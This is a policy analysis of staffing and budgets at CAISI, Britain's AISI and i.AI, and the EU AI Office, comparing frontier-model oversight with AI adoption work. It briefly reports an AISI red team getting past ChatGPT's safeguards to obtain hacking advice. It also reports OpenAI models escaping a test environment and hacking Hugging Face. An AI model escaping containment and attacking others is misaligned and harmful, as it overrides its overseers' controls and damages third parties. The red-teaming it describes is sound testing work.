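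At a hearing in July, Obernolte said the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), agreed that CAISI could use more resources. He said the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted CAISI to be able to recruit them for "tours of duty".

CAISI's small budget is partly a choice by the executive branch, which could increase it without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, so NIST's leaders could move money to CAISI, though they would have to take it from other laboratories during a year of proposed cuts. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

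### How many people could CAISI employ?

The closest official figure to a staff count for CAISI covers all of NIST's AI work, which had 81 posts in 2025 and 93 in 2026. If CAISI's share of the posts matched its share of the money, about a fifth, it would have around 18. This estimate is rough, because a testing centre may spend more or less per person than the rest of NIST. The estimate also leaves out guest researchers and staff on loan from other agencies.

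The Institute for Progress estimated what CAISI would need to carry out its tasks. Its researchers spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared their estimates with staffing at similar bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

They began with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. They multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000 per person. They then added 10% for other overheads. Finally, they added 18% of that larger sum, made up of 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. One member of staff therefore requires a budget of about $454,000, and the number of staff that a budget could support is:

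Implied staff = budget ÷ (1.1 × 1.18 × $350,000)

| Annual budget | What the figure represents | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million | 2026 appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill | 44 |
| $26 million | Institute for Progress's "limited" centre | 57 |
| $27 million | Administration's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress's "equipped" centre | 185 |

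These figures estimate how many staff each budget could support, not actual headcounts. The calculation uses the same salary for everyone, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. It also allows little for computing, only about $680,000 a year at a budget of $10 million. That could seriously limit testing, since AISI's testers found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the largest computing budget they allowed. If computing took 30% of the budget instead of 8%, a $10 million centre could support about 19 people and an $84 million centre about 156.

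Under NIST's plan, the requested increase of $16 million would pay for 34 new posts, close to the 35 the formula implies. NIST's salaries for these posts are lower, averaging about $146,000 against the model's $195,200, but this is offset by higher spending on research contracts, equipment and services. If NIST had to match the model's salaries to attract good candidates, it would have to fill fewer posts or cut other spending.

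Most of those 34 posts would be technical. They include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, two senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity and three administrative or technical support staff. None of the job titles includes biology, although the request covers biological threats. NIST expected the new posts to provide 25 full-time equivalents in the first year, because recruits would start at different times.

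A limited centre could run basic evaluations of new models for cyber, chemical and biological risks, write baseline standards and hold meetings with industry twice a year. It would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects. An equipped centre could run more tests more often and do all the tasks in the Action Plan. The $27 million request would pay for roughly the limited centre. The request also predates Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose hacking abilities surprised much of the government.

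Evaluating a model takes a lot of labour. Its performance depends heavily on its scaffolding, the tools and instructions that testers put around it, so they have to try several arrangements to find out what it can do. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it succeeded by brute force or failed because a question was badly written. A team of 22 would have to do this for each important model while also developing new tests and answering requests from the rest of government.

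The model's precise percentages make the $84 million estimate look more certain than it is. The four main areas of work in the estimate cost $52 million in total, enough for about 149 people at $350,000 each. The Institute for Progress describes a ratio of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would bring the total to between 163 and 173 people, so the formula's figure of 185 is best read as an upper estimate.

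The think tank also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. This is weak evidence of need, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The absolute difference in funding is stronger evidence. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although the biggest frontier developers are American.

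### How much of CAISI's work is about adoption?

CAISI's staff spend some of their time helping others use AI. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST listed five focus areas for the centre. Two were about adoption: spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. The others were tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of the five mentions testing whether American models are dangerous, although the same briefing described national security evaluations at length.

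The Technology Modernization Fund loan was intended from the start both for testing models' "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities with both civilian and military or harmful uses, and for the "secure and effective adoption" of AI by federal agencies. The loan predates both the Action Plan and the 2025 renaming, so adoption was already part of the centre's work when the Trump administration gave it more prominence.

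CAISI also develops ways to test AI products on USAi, GSA's shared platform, under an agreement described in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The tests cover performance, security and how well a product fits into officials' daily work. CAISI and GSA also plan guidelines for assessing a system before an agency installs it and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. GSA said the goal was to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely.

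This work is for adopters, although evaluation specialists do it. CAISI's recruitment page mentions similar projects, including studies of how much AI raises productivity and field tests of which systems users prefer. It also mentions measuring foreign political bias in models, which is neither adoption work nor a test for catastrophic risk.

Security work is harder to classify as adoption or oversight. CAISI's tests of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent help a department decide which agent to buy and show how well a developer has protected its model. One team can serve both purposes at little extra cost, which isn't true of productivity studies.

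The government does not publish how CAISI divides its staff time. If a quarter of 22 people worked on adoption, 16 or 17 would be left for everything else. One of the Institute for Progress's suggestions for raising money is to let other agencies pay CAISI for evaluations. This could increase the adoption share, because agencies are most likely to pay for tests of products they want to use. CAISI might then gain staff without gaining much capacity to examine catastrophic risks.

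### Three leaders and a halt to publication

CAISI has had no stable leadership in 2026. A new director took over in April and left within days, the Associated Press reported. The next resigned after a few months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has since served as acting director while also running the rest of NIST amid proposed budget cuts. Raman is a mechanical engineer by training, and the Senate confirmed him in May.

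The centre also stopped publishing its test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop. Budd (2026) argued that its published work helps other researchers and informs companies about security flaws in Chinese models, and asked the White House to allow publication where possible. In August, members of Congress began asking for an explanation.

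The halt was only partial at first. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the press first reported the order. By November, however, the Associated Press reported that publication had stopped.

This makes the 2027 budget request look odd. NIST measures the success of the extra $16 million by the number of evaluation reports that CAISI publishes. Its target is eight in 2027 with the increase and four without, rising to 12 a year by 2029. CAISI could still do useful work by sending its results privately to developers and other agencies, but Congress and the public would have no easy way to tell whether the extra money had improved its testing.

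### Which other agencies test frontier models?

An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave important testing work to other agencies. According to Budd's letter, it required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

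Involving the NSA makes sense because it has far more experience of offensive hacking than a small standards centre, and its staff can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of real vulnerabilities. CISA, which helps defend critical infrastructure, needs to know what attacks to expect. Yet according to the Institute for Progress, CISA had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release.

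CAISI kept a role in testing models before release. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new process remain confidential, so it is hard to see from outside how the work is divided in practice. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. As Budd described it, the order's classified process concerns cyber capabilities, so it does not settle who should test for biological or chemical risks.

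For those risks, CAISI relies partly on specialists elsewhere in government. Its national security taskforce includes the Energy Department, Homeland Security, the NSA, the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health. Members receive the findings for their own work. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to work with departments such as Energy and Homeland Security to develop tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which would let it hire fewer specialists itself.

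None of these agencies has published how many people it assigns to testing frontier models. Taskforce membership doesn't show this, since a department could contribute a full laboratory team or one official who attends meetings. The missing numbers could change the US total considerably. If the NSA alone had 50 people on this work, the total would be more than three times CAISI's implied staff of 22. The known figures therefore give an estimate of CAISI's size, but only a lower limit for the government as a whole.

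CAISI also has agreements with outside groups such as METR, which evaluates frontier models, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. These give it access to private tests that its own staff would otherwise have to build, but officials still have to judge whether a test is sound.

### The move towards the White House

Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

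In November two former officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account, in which CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether all three have formally changed jobs. Even an informal change matters, because three people could be more than a tenth of CAISI's staff. Kratsios's office is also small, so it has few people to spare for replacing them. It has a budget of about $8 million and an estimated 33 full-time equivalents in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

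Critics fear that CAISI will lose its independence. Political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or an American company, for instance by delaying a warning about a model's hacking abilities. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should make policy on such powerful technology. The concern is stronger while the centre isn't publishing its results, because outsiders can't compare them with what officials say.

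Others think CAISI could gain influence. A technical team inside the Commerce Department may find a serious problem and still struggle to get anyone senior to act on it. With direct access to Kratsios and Cairncross, CAISI could show its results to people who can call a developer or coordinate several agencies within hours. That access might also help the centre get more funding, which Kratsios has said it could use.

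Both could happen, since a team can have the president's attention and still be unable to publish what it finds. So far the evidence for lost independence is stronger. CAISI has stopped publishing, and the promised money and stable leadership have not appeared. But it was never fully independent, because it has always belonged to a department whose secretary can change its priorities. It also stopped publishing months before the planned transfer of staff, so the transfer cannot have been the cause, although Kratsios and Cairncross may already have been helping to run the centre by then.

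In October Trump also gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the job of coordinating the government's work on AI. Clayton leads a task force that has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. If the 120 days began with the announcement on 5 October, the report is due in early February 2027. Clayton's appointment gives the intelligence agencies another way to influence AI policy, alongside the NSA's role under the June order, and adds a third senior official with a say over CAISI's work.

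## How does Britain divide its AI specialists?

AISI, Britain's specialist unit for testing frontier models, has more than 100 technical staff, while i.AI, the specialist unit for building AI tools, has about 60 people in all. Across the whole state, however, Britain almost certainly employs more AI specialists to adopt AI than to oversee frontier developers.

The two units make a useful comparison because Rishi Sunak's government launched both in November 2023, and from 2024 both were part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged DSIT with the Department for Business and Trade and returned responsibility for "digital" to the culture department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that this left it unclear which department would house the Government Digital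 Service (GDS), which contains i.AI. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed the institute as part of DSIT.

### i.AI's slow recruitment

i.AI started small. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, planned a team of 30 technical experts with a budget of about £5 million a year, according to Computer Weekly. In February 2024 Dowden promised to expand it to 70. By September the unit had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff, as Trendall (2024), in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*, reported. Their jobs ranged from AI engineering and evaluation to product delivery.

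Nine months later the Incubator for AI (i.AI) had 46 employees, a net gain of about three, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025). i.AI now puts its staff at about 60, most of them from outside the civil service, but that is still short of Dowden's target.

In the financial year to March 2025, the unit also spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget, including £3.7 million on salaries. In reply to a freedom of information request, DSIT blamed the underspend mainly on recruitment delays.

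Salaries for unfilled posts can explain only part of the £7 million shortfall. If £3.7 million paid for about 44 people, each cost roughly £84,000, so another 26 would have cost about £2.2 million. That leaves nearly £5 million unexplained, some of which may have been meant for contractors, computing or projects that could not start without the missing staff.

i.AI does not seem to have lacked applicants, at least by 2025. Its recent vacancies had attracted nearly 250 applications, according to a person familiar with the matter. DSIT rejected the claims of hiring problems and said that finding the best people can take time. Both accounts could be right. A unit may have plenty of applicants but few with the skills it needs, or lose the good ones to better-paid jobs while it makes up its mind.

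### What i.AI has built

The best published evidence of savings is for Consult, a tool that sorts replies to public consultations. DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that Consult had saved 2,418 staff hours and £200,000 on three consultations. Each consultation therefore saved about 800 hours, roughly half of one official's working year. The savings equal £83 an hour, well above the cost of a typical civil servant, so the £200,000 may include fees that departments would otherwise have paid to outside analysts.

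In one pilot, the tool's output needed changes in 40% of cases, though DSIT described the tool as matching human accuracy. These were not necessarily mistakes, since two people sorting the same replies would sometimes disagree, but officials evidently still had a lot of checking to do.

*Building a Better Britain with AI*, the Incubator for AI's home page, credits Consult with saving 200,000 hours, much more than DSIT's figure. At DSIT's rate of 800 hours per consultation, that would take about 250 consultations. The larger number could be a projection, a later total, or the result of confusing pounds with hours. DSIT's figure is safer because it comes from accounts presented to Parliament and applies to a stated number of consultations.

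Redbox, another i.AI tool, summarises official material such as Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. More than 3,100 civil servants had access to it in 2024–25, and about 2,000 of them used it each month by April 2025. Nearly two thirds is a good share for optional software, but it does not show whether Redbox made their work faster or better. In July 2026, DSIT described the tool as still in active use, although i.AI's home page no longer features it.

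Extract turns old planning documents into data that councils can use. According to DSIT, it cut the time needed to process a document from two hours to 40 seconds, which makes it 180 times faster. If someone had to spend ten minutes checking each result, the whole job would be about 11 times faster. More than 120 councils are using Extract to convert their records, so even the smaller gain could save a lot of time.

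i.AI's other products include Minute, which transcribes meetings for council workers, and Caddy, which helps Citizens Advice staff answer complicated questions. The unit is also testing whether AI can improve the prescribing of medicines, and 146 teachers are helping it write tests for AI tutors. All this takes people who understand planning, schools or hospitals as well as people who understand models, which is why AI engineers make up only part of the staff.

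### Why AISI grew faster

AISI began with much more money and stronger political support than i.AI. In 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Also in 2023, the government gave a new frontier AI task force an initial £100 million, and in November it turned the task force into AISI. Dowden's first plan for i.AI called for about £5 million a year.

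Senior people at AISI also had direct access to the prime minister. Jade Leung, a former head of governance at OpenAI, was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 Leung became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This taskforce is separate from the one set up in 2023. Researchers who want to influence policy can expect their findings to reach ministers quickly.

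AISI's work is probably its biggest advantage in recruitment. An engineer who wants to build AI assistants can choose among hundreds of employers, many of which pay better than i.AI, but someone who wants to test several companies' unreleased models for catastrophic risks has very few. AISI can offer that work, along with priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

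Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist who studied at Harvard, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco and now leads a red team there. He and colleagues took about six hours to get past the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. They share their results with the developers, who try to fix the weaknesses and report back. Few other jobs let someone his age help improve the security of several rival companies' products.

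Joining AISI can be expensive. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by the middle of 2026. Other recruits have turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The number of people who care enough about the work to accept such losses is limited, so AISI's success does not prove that the government could recruit ten times as many on the same terms.

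AISI has also drawn staff from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until recently, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and other employees also had intelligence backgrounds. They bring knowledge of real attacks that few academics have. People who already hold a security clearance may also be able to start sensitive work sooner. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell now direct the institute, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

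The institute's security links became more prominent when it changed its name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The change may have made the institute more attractive to security specialists and less so to researchers interested in other harms.

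Part of the difference in size was planned. The government wanted 70 people at i.AI, so the unit would have been smaller than AISI even if it had filled every post on time.

### AISI's budget and the £360 million figure

In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) budgets £60 million a year for AISI from 2026–27 to 2029–30, slightly less than the £66 million it received in 2025–26. DSIT describes this as enough to maintain current operations. Since the amount does not rise with inflation, it would gradually pay for fewer people.

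In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how many years. If spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, the money would raise AISI's annual budget to £100 million.

The New York Times gave a much larger figure, describing AISI as "backed by" £360 million of government money. This is a total for several years, which the article does not specify. DSIT's allocations for the five years from 2025–26 to 2029–30 add up to £306 million, so the remaining £54 million probably covers earlier spending. The article appeared months before the October announcement of £120 million, so its figure cannot be the sum of that money and the four-year settlement of £240 million, although the two also total £360 million.

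| | i.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2026 | About 60 in all | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams |
| Latest known annual budget | £12 million in 2024–25, of which it spent £5 million | £60 million planned for 2026–27 |
| Main output | AI tools for officials, councils and other public services | Tests of more than 30 advanced models, and research on risks and safeguards |

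AISI's budget is five times i.AI's 2024–25 allocation, but it could not necessarily employ five times as many people. The budgets are for different years and pay for different things. AISI supports outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants, and frontier testing needs a lot of computing.

### What AISI can and cannot do

AISI has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. A unit can only work that fast if it already has the necessary staff, computing power and tests.

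AISI has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). AISI had the same number of specialists during that time, but they could not test the new models, which is the part of their job that matters most just before a release.

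*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Ministers have no power to halt the release of a dangerous model, and developers have no duty to report serious incidents. AISI can tell a company that its safeguards are weak, but the company may disagree and release the model anyway.

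It is also unclear how much the AI Security Institute (AISI) knows about how companies make their models. The institute advertises "privileged access" to developers' methods, but the New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained. AISI may see some safety work without learning the details of training. Testing a finished model cannot fully explain how it came to behave as it does.

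The institute's 100 technical specialists are a large team for testing and research, but Britain has no comparable team of frontier AI inspectors with powers to enter a company, demand records or impose a fine. If Parliament wanted an inspectorate as well, staffing it would require lawyers, investigators and more technical staff.

AISI's staff also do some work beyond testing. A former member of staff and a colleague at the institute developed training that has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. The training gives other departments a basic understanding of frontier AI but doesn't turn their staff into frontier testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build up Britain's private AI testing industry, but warn it against overstretching its technical staff by leading the use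 of AI in public services.

### Counting the rest of the civil service

The comparison changes once it includes the rest of the civil service, because i.AI is only a small part of the adoption effort. In January 2025 i.AI became part of the new GDS, along with the older digital service and two other bodies. Most of the new GDS's best-known products, such as the GOV.UK app and the One Login identity system, are not mainly AI projects, but AI tools depend on the same data, software and security staff.

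DSIT added another adoption team, CustomerFirst, in January 2026. The unit combines civil servants with people from the private sector and uses AI and other technology to redesign public services, starting with those at the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency. Departments are also using the Frontier AI Exemplars, AI projects that DSIT developed for use across government.

Government Digital and Data, the civil service's digital profession, is far larger than any of these units. Its members made up 5.2% of civil servants in March 2025 (about 26,000 of roughly 500,000 people), up from 3.6% four years earlier. They include software developers, data analysts and cybersecurity staff, and DSIT does not say how many specialise in AI.

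Even a small fraction of the digital profession would outnumber AISI's testers. The table shows AISI's share of Britain's AI specialists under different assumptions, taking AISI to have 100 technical staff and the digital profession to have 26,000 people.

| Share of digital staff who specialise in AI adoption or internal governance | Number of people | AISI's share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|
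| 0.4% | 104 | 49% |
| 1% | 260 | 28% |
| 2% | 520 | 16% |
| 5% | 1,300 | 7% |

Adoption and internal governance therefore employ more AI specialists than AISI if more than about one in 260 digital civil servants specialises in AI. i.AI probably provides several dozen of the 100 people needed to match AISI. For AISI to stay ahead, the Department for Work and Pensions, the tax authority and every other department would have to supply fewer than 100 between them. That is very unlikely, given that the government already uses machine learning to look for benefit fraud.

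The table leaves out people on both sides. Contractors and council staff would add to the adoption count. Any intelligence officers who study frontier models would add to the oversight count, although the agencies do not publish how many there are. If even 2% of digital civil servants specialise in AI, there would have to be hundreds of these officers for oversight to outnumber adoption.

### The one-in-ten target and training

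The government wants one civil servant in ten to work in a digital or data role by 2030. In a civil service of 500,000, that would mean about 50,000 people, or 24,000 more than in March 2025. The share rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points a year between 2021 and 2025, but it would have to rise by nearly one point a year to meet the target. At the earlier pace, it would reach only about 7.2% by March 2030.

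Ministers could get closer to the target without hiring anyone. If the civil service shrank to 450,000 and kept all its digital staff, their share would rise to 5.8%. Ministers could also reclassify existing jobs as digital. The percentage could therefore rise without any increase in the government's ability to build AI systems.

The government can also meet the target by retraining existing staff through the AI Accelerator, which prepares people in government digital jobs for more specialised AI work. This may be quicker than competing with technology companies for experienced engineers, and the trainees already know how their departments work. But it takes them away from other digital jobs, at least for a while, so it does not increase the total number of digital staff.

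In June 2025 DSIT announced a much bigger programme for general skills, a partnership with Google Cloud to train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital skills and AI by 2030. Most of them will learn to use these tools in their existing jobs, so counting them as AI specialists would be misleading. AI use is already common in the civil service. In its latest survey, 27% of all respondents and 57% of those at DSIT said that AI saves them at least an hour a week.

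These schemes train people mainly to modernise the government's own services, not to oversee frontier developers. Some trainees might eventually move to AISI.

### Defence

The Ministry of Defence also has people working on AI adoption. It set up a Defence AI Centre in 2022 to help the armed forces use the technology, and a separate unit has worked on policy for AI and autonomous systems. Neither exists to supervise frontier developers. Members of the armed forces are not civil servants, so the 5.2% figure excludes any who work on AI.

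Without a reliable head count for these units, the number of AI specialists the ministry employs is unknown. Defence companies may also do much of the technical work. AISI's share of British AI specialists would almost certainly be smaller in a full count.

The ministry has some connection with oversight through its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which partners with AISI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) treated this partnership as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence. That is possible, but weapons scientists could also help AISI judge whether a model's advice on chemical or biological weapons would work. The partnership alone does not show that AISI's staff have moved into helping the military adopt AI.

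### Using AI for security

Recent spending also favours the use of AI, even when ministers present it as protection against the technology's risks. The security part of the October 2026 package was worth £415 million, of which AISI's £120 million made up 29%. Another £230 million will pay for AI systems that defend the country:

- £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
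- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems across the economy and critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents to improve cyber defences

The remaining £65 million is for monitoring diseases and developing medical countermeasures. These projects could reduce the harm from a dangerous model, but their staff will mostly build and run AI systems, so the work counts as adoption rather than frontier oversight. The government could therefore employ many more specialists in "AI security" while adding relatively few people who test frontier developers' systems.

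## How do the EU and other governments divide theirs?

The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, and about half of them worked in the two units that apply the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Most of the others promoted AI research and the use of AI in Europe. Australia, Canada and Japan also have separate bodies for using AI and for studying its risks, but much less data is available on them.

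The EU's AI Office opened in 2024 within the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. It also promotes AI, but largely to companies, hospitals and universities, so most of that promotion does not count as adoption work.

### Who works where in the AI Office

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) contains the fullest staff breakdown, which came from a Commission official. The AI Safety unit, which deals with the most capable models, had 38 people, and the Regulation and Compliance unit had 34. That leaves 73 for the other four units, which the European Commission lists as robotics and research excellence, innovation and policy coordination, health and life science, and "societal good".

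Other counts of the safety staff are close to this one. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number at 36. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A few arrivals and departures could explain the difference.

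Frontier oversight takes up 26% of the office's staff if only the safety unit counts, and 50% if the compliance unit counts too. The true share is probably in between, because the compliance unit also deals with banned uses of AI, high-risk systems such as those in medical devices, and labels on AI-generated content.

The office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and on the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model. The figure of 145 does not include the panel's experts or the agency's staff.

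### A slow start to recruitment

In December 2024 the EU AI Office had about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act, according to an article by the German MEP Axel Voss in the European Business Review. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In July 2026 it was still 15 short.

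If the counts are comparable, enforcement accounted for about 42 of the roughly 60 people added in 19 months. The number working on the AI Act rose from about 30 to 72, while the number doing everything else rose from about 55 to 73.

Senior posts were especially slow to fill. The safety unit had no head until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, got the job (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce until July 2026 that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and control of AI systems, would fill the post.

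Transformer blamed the EU AI Office's hiring problems on slow procedures, rigid pay scales and a small pool of eligible people. Some candidates took other jobs while waiting for the Commission to decide. Commission staff must be EU citizens, whereas Britain's AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. The office had earlier recruited a researcher from AISI, and others from Google and Oxford.

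### Why enforcement needs lawyers and paralegals

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order them to correct problems and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. The developers' duties had begun a year earlier, and during that year the Commission held technical discussions with them about how they assessed and reduced risks.

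These powers create work that a voluntary testing programme does not have. Testers at AISI or CAISI who find a weakness can report it to the developer and move on to the next model. An official in Brussels who wants to punish a company for the same weakness has to show that the company broke a particular rule, give it a chance to respond, and keep records good enough to defend the decision in court.

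The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 contract staff in 2027, gives a good idea of who does this work:

- Technology specialists test models and investigate possible breaches. The call mentions expertise in loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.
- Legal officers join the same case teams. They need at least two years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including work on investigations, audits or compliance.
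- Operations specialists sort incoming messages, follow up with companies and notice missed deadlines.
- Paralegals manage case files and do a first review of the evidence.

Of the four profiles, only the technology specialists clearly match a role on a testing team. The call doesn't break down the 40 jobs by profile, so anywhere from a handful to a large majority could go to testers.

The law also creates work that the office does not choose. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. Members of the public can submit complaints, and employees can report their companies through a confidential channel. The office needs staff to read all of this, even if it investigates only a few cases.

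The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

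One of these incidents shows why technical staff cannot do the job alone. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the Commission could act, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. An engineer could reconstruct the attack, but judging whether it broke the law also takes legal expertise.

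Lawyers, by contrast, can demand a developer's test results but may be unable to tell whether the tests were any good. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two MEPs and several researchers warned that the Act's most demanding rules rely on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, including those about evaluation results and the amount of computing a company used.

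An agency can also build a large technical team without enforcement powers. AISI has none, yet its technical staff of more than 100 outnumber everyone in the AI Office's safety and compliance units combined.

### The 38 posts in the Digital Omnibus

The strongest evidence that legal duties create posts comes from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The Commission's proposal put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's chatbot, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. This supervision could involve examining training data and source code, handling serious incidents and imposing fines.

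The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, according to the financial statement in the copy of the proposal on the Council of the EU's website. The office could move 15 people from other work, including five officials and five contract staff with legal or similar experience, and would need 38 new people.

Published accounts differ on whether these 38 posts already exist. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described an expansion already under way, but Soares reported a day earlier that the posts were only a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The job call supports Soares's account, because its 40 or so vacancies are subject to the same budget. Those vacancies are probably largely the same posts, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

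Parliament approved the 2027 budget in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). It is unclear whether the budget includes money for the new staff.

If all 38 joined the safety and compliance units, those units would have 110 people, still well below the 200 that Voss has called for. Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

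Many of the new staff may do little frontier oversight. Some will check whether chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine, which matters to consumers but has little to do with catastrophic risk. Others may examine a company's chatbot together with the model it runs on, an approach the Commission expected to improve its evaluations of both.

### What the EU spends on promoting AI

Digital Europe, a programme that supports the use of digital technology, funds the 38 posts. The Commission justified this by saying that the amendment would help speed up the development and deployment of AI. For 2027, it planned to pay the enforcement staff from the programme's AI budget, which is meant for spreading AI.

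The proposal set aside only about €4.9 million to pay 48 contract staff and seconded national experts in 2027, or roughly €101,000 each. They are the 38 new people and 10 of those moving from other work.

By contrast, the Commission said in October 2025 that it would mobilise about €1 billion for its Apply AI strategy, which aims to spread AI through European industry and public services. That figure is a poor guide to government hiring, because much of the money is for projects outside the Commission. According to the OECD, the AI Office also manages the Apply AI Alliance, a forum linked to the strategy. It isn't clear how many of the 73 staff outside the safety and compliance units work on the strategy.

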